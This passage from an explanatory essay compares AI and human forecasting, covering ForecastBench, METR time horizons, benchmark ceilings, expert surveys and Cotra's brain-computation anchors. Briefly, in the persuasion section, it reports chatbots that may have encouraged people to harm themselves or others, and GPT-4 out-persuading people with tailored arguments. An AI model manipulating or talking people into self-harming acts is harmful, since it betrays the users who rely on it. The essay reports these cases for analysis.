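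Winning one contest of fifty questions is weak evidence of greater skill, because that is far too few to separate forecasters of similar ability. When hundreds of people and bots enter, the winner needs luck as well as ability. Halfway through the summer, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were back in it, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th. In a guide to their essay, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had changed their minds about the future of AI after a single disappointing product, and the same caution applies to a single victory.

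The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Earlier in 2026, its figures suggested that AI would catch up by the middle of 2027, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up already. The best system, Cassi, was slightly ahead of the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, a lead that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

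The comparison has two problems. *The copier line*, an independent analysis, points out that the superforecasters' adjusted score has not changed since July 2024, so newer AI systems are competing with an old human result. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current prediction market price on some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do very well on those questions by copying the market, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score reflects good judgment.

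The company Good Judgment also objects to the announcement, but it sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that many of the questions concern interest rates, share prices and temperatures, which have long records to learn from, while the company's clients tend to ask about new situations with little data. Its *Not So Fast* adds that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting. It describes a case in which a market shifted without any real signal from the US central bank, and the superforecasters rightly kept their forecast. These points are reasonable, but the company also quotes Metaculus as saying that its professionals have led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest, which is no longer true after the spring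 2026 result.

### What a tie can and can't show

Equal scores in forecasting could mean that people and bots are both near the limit, or that the bots are overtaking people. In the next few tournaments, the gap should stay near zero if both are near the limit, and the bots should pull ahead if they are overtaking people. Alexander noted that the bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on his scale, and he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

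There is already some evidence that the best humans can be surpassed at both prediction and persuasion. If two forecasters with the same information had each reached the best possible forecast, they would agree. Suppose they are equally accurate overall, but one gives an event 60% and the other gives it 80%. Their average, 70%, has a Brier score 0.01 better than the mean of their two scores, whether or not the event happens. Averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters who disagree therefore always improves on their accuracy.

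The Metaculus teams did disagree. The width of the spring 2026 confidence interval implies that their scores on individual questions typically differed by something like 18 points, roughly the gap between giving an outcome 50% and giving it 60%. Averaging two such forecasts would improve the Brier score by about 0.0025, much less than the 0.13 by which professionals beat constant guesses of 50%. But this is only a minimum for the possible improvement, because both teams may lack the same information, which averaging can't supply.

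Even if machines only ever matched the best human forecasters in accuracy, they would still be faster and cheaper. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and gave an estimate of 7% after five minutes, for $8. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks to research such a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

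AI systems can make large profits without being much more accurate than the best people, perhaps because they can search far more markets. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A person who finds a mispriced bet can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, and then has to spend hours looking for another. A program can examine hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat these returns, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

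Forecasting contests also leave out much of what makes a forecaster useful. They reward good answers to precise questions written by someone else, usually about the coming months. In 2019, a forecaster who thought to ask about a pandemic would have been more useful than one who gave slightly better odds on the next British election. Nobody has a good measure of how people and machines compare at choosing questions.

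### Talking people into things

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is narrower than many summaries suggest. It is about persuading people to act against their own interest, for example by handing over their savings, which is harder than changing their opinion about a tax.

Chance seems less likely to limit persuasion than forecasting. Persuasion usually fails because of the listener, who may have good reasons to refuse, may distrust the speaker or may have stopped listening. Some people would refuse whatever anyone said. The limit is the share of people whom the best possible choice of words would persuade, and we can't tell how large that share is from the fact that human salespeople often fail.

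*AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponents in most one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. Those opponents were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't test a prediction about trained persuaders. The essay also lists cases where chatbots may have encouraged people to harm themselves or others. If the chatbots were responsible, that would show AI can sometimes talk people into acting against their interests, but not that it does so better than a manipulative person. Reeves wrote in July 2026 that he didn't believe AI was already superhuman at persuasion, though he would tentatively accept persuasion as a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis.

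A better test would compare AI with people who persuade for a living, such as charity fundraisers, and would count donations instead of asking people what they think. If AI raised three times as much as the fundraisers under the same conditions, they would have been achieving at most a third of what was possible. A tie would be harder to interpret, as it is in forecasting.

Even a lead that large wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, because a small gift to charity isn't usually against the donor's interest. But they based the prediction on the claim that human performance is already close to the limit. If that proved false for donations, they would need another reason to believe it about acts that harm the person persuaded. People may be more cautious when they have something to lose, which could shrink the advantage of any persuader, human or machine.

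To test the prediction exactly as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, researchers would need AI systems and skilled swindlers to compete at talking people into decisions that really hurt them, which ethics committees are unlikely to approve. Researchers could instead use games in which following the persuader's advice costs a player a few dollars, and see whether AI does better than skilled human persuaders when the listener has a reason to resist.

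## Human level as the finishing line in AI forecasts

Many AI forecasters ask only when machines will reach the human level. This can be harmless, but a human standard can distort a forecast if it determines how they measure progress or where their scale ends.

### What the surveys ask

The best-known surveys of expert opinion come from Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The combined answers gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace and colleagues call high-level machine intelligence. When the question was about machines being able to do the same for every occupation, the combined answers gave an even chance by 2116.

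Occupations consist largely of tasks, so it is odd that the dates for the two are 69 years apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the later date also requiring businesses to put the machines to work. But Grace and colleagues had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. More probably, researchers took "task" to mean something like an exam question and "occupation" to mean something like everything a nurse does in a week.

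Smaller changes in wording matter too. A survey can ask how likely something is within twenty years, or how many years it will take to become 50% likely. Sarma and colleagues report that this choice can shift the forecast date by ten to fifteen years, though a forecaster with settled views would give matching answers. The dates also moved a lot between surveys. A year earlier, researchers had put the two milestones at 2060 and 2164.

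These surveys do not treat human ability as a limit. Machines would reach the human level at different times on different tasks, so a machine that beat human workers at every task would be far ahead of them at many. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that milestone, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

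### Counting the brain's computations

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and guessed that running a transformative program would take about ten times as many, in case engineers' designs were less efficient than evolution's.

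Training a program takes far more computation than running it, and nobody knew how much more. Cotra therefore made several estimates, which she called anchors. The lowest compares training with growing up. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain's computation up to that age is:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

The highest estimate compares training with evolution. It adds up all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared, which is about 10⁴¹ operations.

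Cotra gave these two anchors only 15% of the weight between them. She gave 65% to three estimates based on how much training artificial neural networks need. Larger networks need more examples, and each example takes more computation if feedback on the network's performance is delayed. Feedback is immediate for a program that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one that runs a business. She gave another 10% to an estimate based on the size of the human genome and kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was right. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly programs would become more efficient and how much developers would spend. Together, the weights and projections gave an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

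In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the method of using the brain's computation to forecast when AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought brains and programs use computation as differently as they use electricity, so we can infer little about how much a program needs from how much the brain uses. The amount a program needs also depends on what its designers know, and a good idea could reduce it enormously. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by 2010.

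Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that the anchors were still useful as rough bounds, because it would be surprising if developers needed more computation than evolution had used. That seems right for the upper bound, but the lower one has been less useful. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the figure for a human brain growing to adulthood, and GPT-4 still lacked many abilities of an ordinary adult.

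In 2022 Cotra moved her median date to about 2040. She was now using a lower threshold, and thought that training on short tasks might be enough to reach it. By early 2026 she was working at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she put the chance that AI would take over all AI research by the end of that year at about 10%.

Cotra used the brain as a benchmark, but her method doesn't make progress stop at that level. In her projections, developers' computing power keeps growing after it reaches the required amount. If it grew tenfold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would be ten billion times larger a decade later.

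Cotra has since used the same measure to suggest that a machine is ahead of people. In June 2026 Anthropic's model Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she thinks is close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. A brain would do about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations in that time. A leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or part of a word, so it would have to process about 450 million of these to match the brain's total. Cotra concludes on Planned Obsolescence that Fable learned the game much more efficiently than a child would. Her comparison leaves out what the child and the model had learned before they started playing, which for Fable included a large share of everything people have written.

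### Scores that stop at 100

Tests can add a finishing line by accident, because nobody can score more than 100%. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That score can rise by only six more points, however much better at mathematics AI becomes.

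Scores can level off even while a system keeps improving at a constant rate. Suppose that its odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) double every three months. If it starts at 6%, its scores will be:

6%, 11%, 20%, 34%, 51%, 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97%, 98%

The gains grow to 17 points in the middle and shrink to one or two at the end. Someone who saw only the last four scores might think the system was reaching its limit. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that, at the low end of such a curve, going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

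Errors in a test's answer key can also keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. When it appeared in January 2025, the best models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. If 10% of the official answers on a test are wrong, a system that knew everything would score about 90%. Scores would level off there, and anyone who already expected machines to stop near human expert level could take the plateau as confirmation.

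Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often become too easy within two years. A measure that doesn't use test questions might last longer. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one such measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Human performance is at least a measure that forecasters understand.

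### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's measure, the time horizon, has no maximum score. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes on half its attempts. To find it, METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

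The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. It also averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people roughly that long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

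In March 2025 Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated the best horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 METR had few tasks hard enough to test the newest models, and its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned that the graph might soon be obsolete. The choice of statistical method also began to affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

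METR then added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, but they did worse when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

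Human working time is also limited as a measure of AI ability. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and a forty-year career of 80,000 hours in about three and a half years. No one could time a person on a task longer than a career, or on a task that no person can do. For example, the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents found has no human working time, because no mathematician had finished it.

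METR already has a mild form of this problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) notes that METR has to estimate the length of tasks that none of its testers completed. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and including them would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress on METR's tasks is better established than any particular horizon.

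Very long tasks may also be less difficult than their length suggests. Planned Obsolescence compares them to a school arithmetic test with 100 questions, which amounts to 100 separate tasks of 30 seconds each. A team can divide up most projects that would take one person a year, though ten people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug. If AI systems can divide projects in the same way, a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. One of her colleagues suggests measuring how long a large team would take instead of one person, but that can't be measured either for tasks no team can do.

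### How the forecasts fared

Todd compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Reading their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of that year, and models reached that level in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

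Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

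In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she gave an easier task about an 80% chance and a harder one about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions on 13 August with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
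| Organising | Run a child's birthday party: unclear | Run a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film like those at festivals: not done |
| Designing games | Make a poor but saleable two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper worthy of a top journal: ambiguous |

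The last result is ambiguous because AI had proved new theorems but might not have been able to explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities were more accurate than that suggests, because they implied about five successes by the end of December, and by mid-August she had two clear ones and two more that she thought likely. She also notes on Planned Obsolescence that she chose easily specified tasks, which tend to suit AI.

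Her forecast for METR's measure shows how hard it can be to tell whether a prediction has failed. In January she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing Opus 4.6, she decided this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast she had abandoned. But METR's figure comes from harder tasks, so it may not show what models would have achieved on the old ones.

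### Why so many forecasts were too slow

If forecasters assumed that machines couldn't surpass the best people, their forecasts should have been wrong mainly near and above that level. Some evidence fits this pattern, since the researchers surveyed made their largest error on a problem that no human had solved. Their median date for it was 2054, later than 2047, the date by which respondents to the 2023 survey expected machines to beat people at every task. The two dates come from different surveys, but they suggest that many researchers expected machines to need extra time to surpass human mathematicians.

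But forecasts of AI progress were also too slow for milestones far below any human limit. Skilled programmers could already do three-hour software tasks, and other companies had earned more than $90 billion in a year, so a belief in a human ceiling can't explain why these forecasts were too slow.

Todd gives more ordinary reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress matched or exceeded the new trend. A single wrong guess about the pace would make forecasts of test scores, time horizons and revenue too low, so these misses are not independent evidence of a general bias. Todd's study also covers only eighteen months, in which progress was unusually fast.

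Another of his mistakes looks more anthropocentric. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. People find the second much harder, but the gap may be smaller for a system that can check its own proofs. His concern was still reasonable in early 2025, when AI had solved few important open problems. Bias may have contributed to the error about mathematics, but on present evidence, misjudged trends explain most of the misses.

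### Trends that may not last

Forecasters can also expect change too soon. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years, because they would read scans better than any person. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why he was "way early". When scans became cheaper to read, hospitals did more of them. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to anybody. Most radiologists do much more than that, so he could infer little about the rest of their job from a trend in reading scans.

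Critics see the same mistake in how people use METR's graph. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, since an engineer whose programs worked half the time would soon lose her job. He also notes that the graph covers only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR for using unrealistic tasks and timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. The tasks rarely involve working with others, mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and a program has to be able to score every answer.

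Results from real work support some of this. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the graph and forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI does in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models had about the same success rate on METR tasks that would take a person 27 hours, roughly ten times as long.

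Part of this gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's testers are like new employees who have never seen the project. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer much longer. The agents were also improving quickly at real work. They completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long by October.

A graph alone can't show whether its trend will last. METR fits an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage in each period, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The alternative is an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of its ceiling. This is a good reason not to assume a ceiling at the human level or anywhere else without further evidence, and an equally good reason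 not to assume there is none.

Anyone who expects a trend to continue should therefore say what will sustain it. The usual answer is more computing power, but that depends partly on spending, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, annual spending of $500 billion would exceed the world economy's current output within six years, so its growth must slow well before then. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and programs would still cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least three-quarters each year. But that would mostly mean more of what today's systems can do, and wouldn't guarantee new abilities.

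AI might also sustain the trend by speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to the use of AI. The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. The findings are some evidence that AI could keep progress going, but they don't show how long the speed-up will last.

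### What forecasters recommend

Genewein and colleagues want researchers to study what could slow AI progress and to track each obstacle with numbers. A forecaster who expects progress to halt would then have to name the cause, and others could check whether it is present.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026), for example, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of how developers use reinforcement learning. They could increase it very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power. Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold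 a year. If growth hasn't slowed by the end of 2027, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic too. According to Infobae, it found no major ones in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the review.

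Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures instead of planning around a single date, and that they decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Cotra had reported by early March that agents could already do a few very precisely specified projects of that length, such as writing a web browser, though not perfectly. A government that adopted the first trigger would need to say whether these projects count.

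Sarma and colleagues also want independent researchers to try to break influential forecasting models and keep writing new test questions that developers can't see. Naam recommends relying more on data from real work, which some companies now publish. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI laboratories to report how far AI is speeding up their research. Marcus would look at much higher success rates, such as 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short.

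Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends writing out a possible future year by year. In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says this can make an idea seem more plausible or expose gaps in it. In a 2021 story, he foresaw that developers would stop relying on larger models and instead give models more time to work before answering. He underestimated how many people would be talking to chatbots by 2026, expecting hundreds of millions. He also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, and he expected far more AI propaganda than he has seen.
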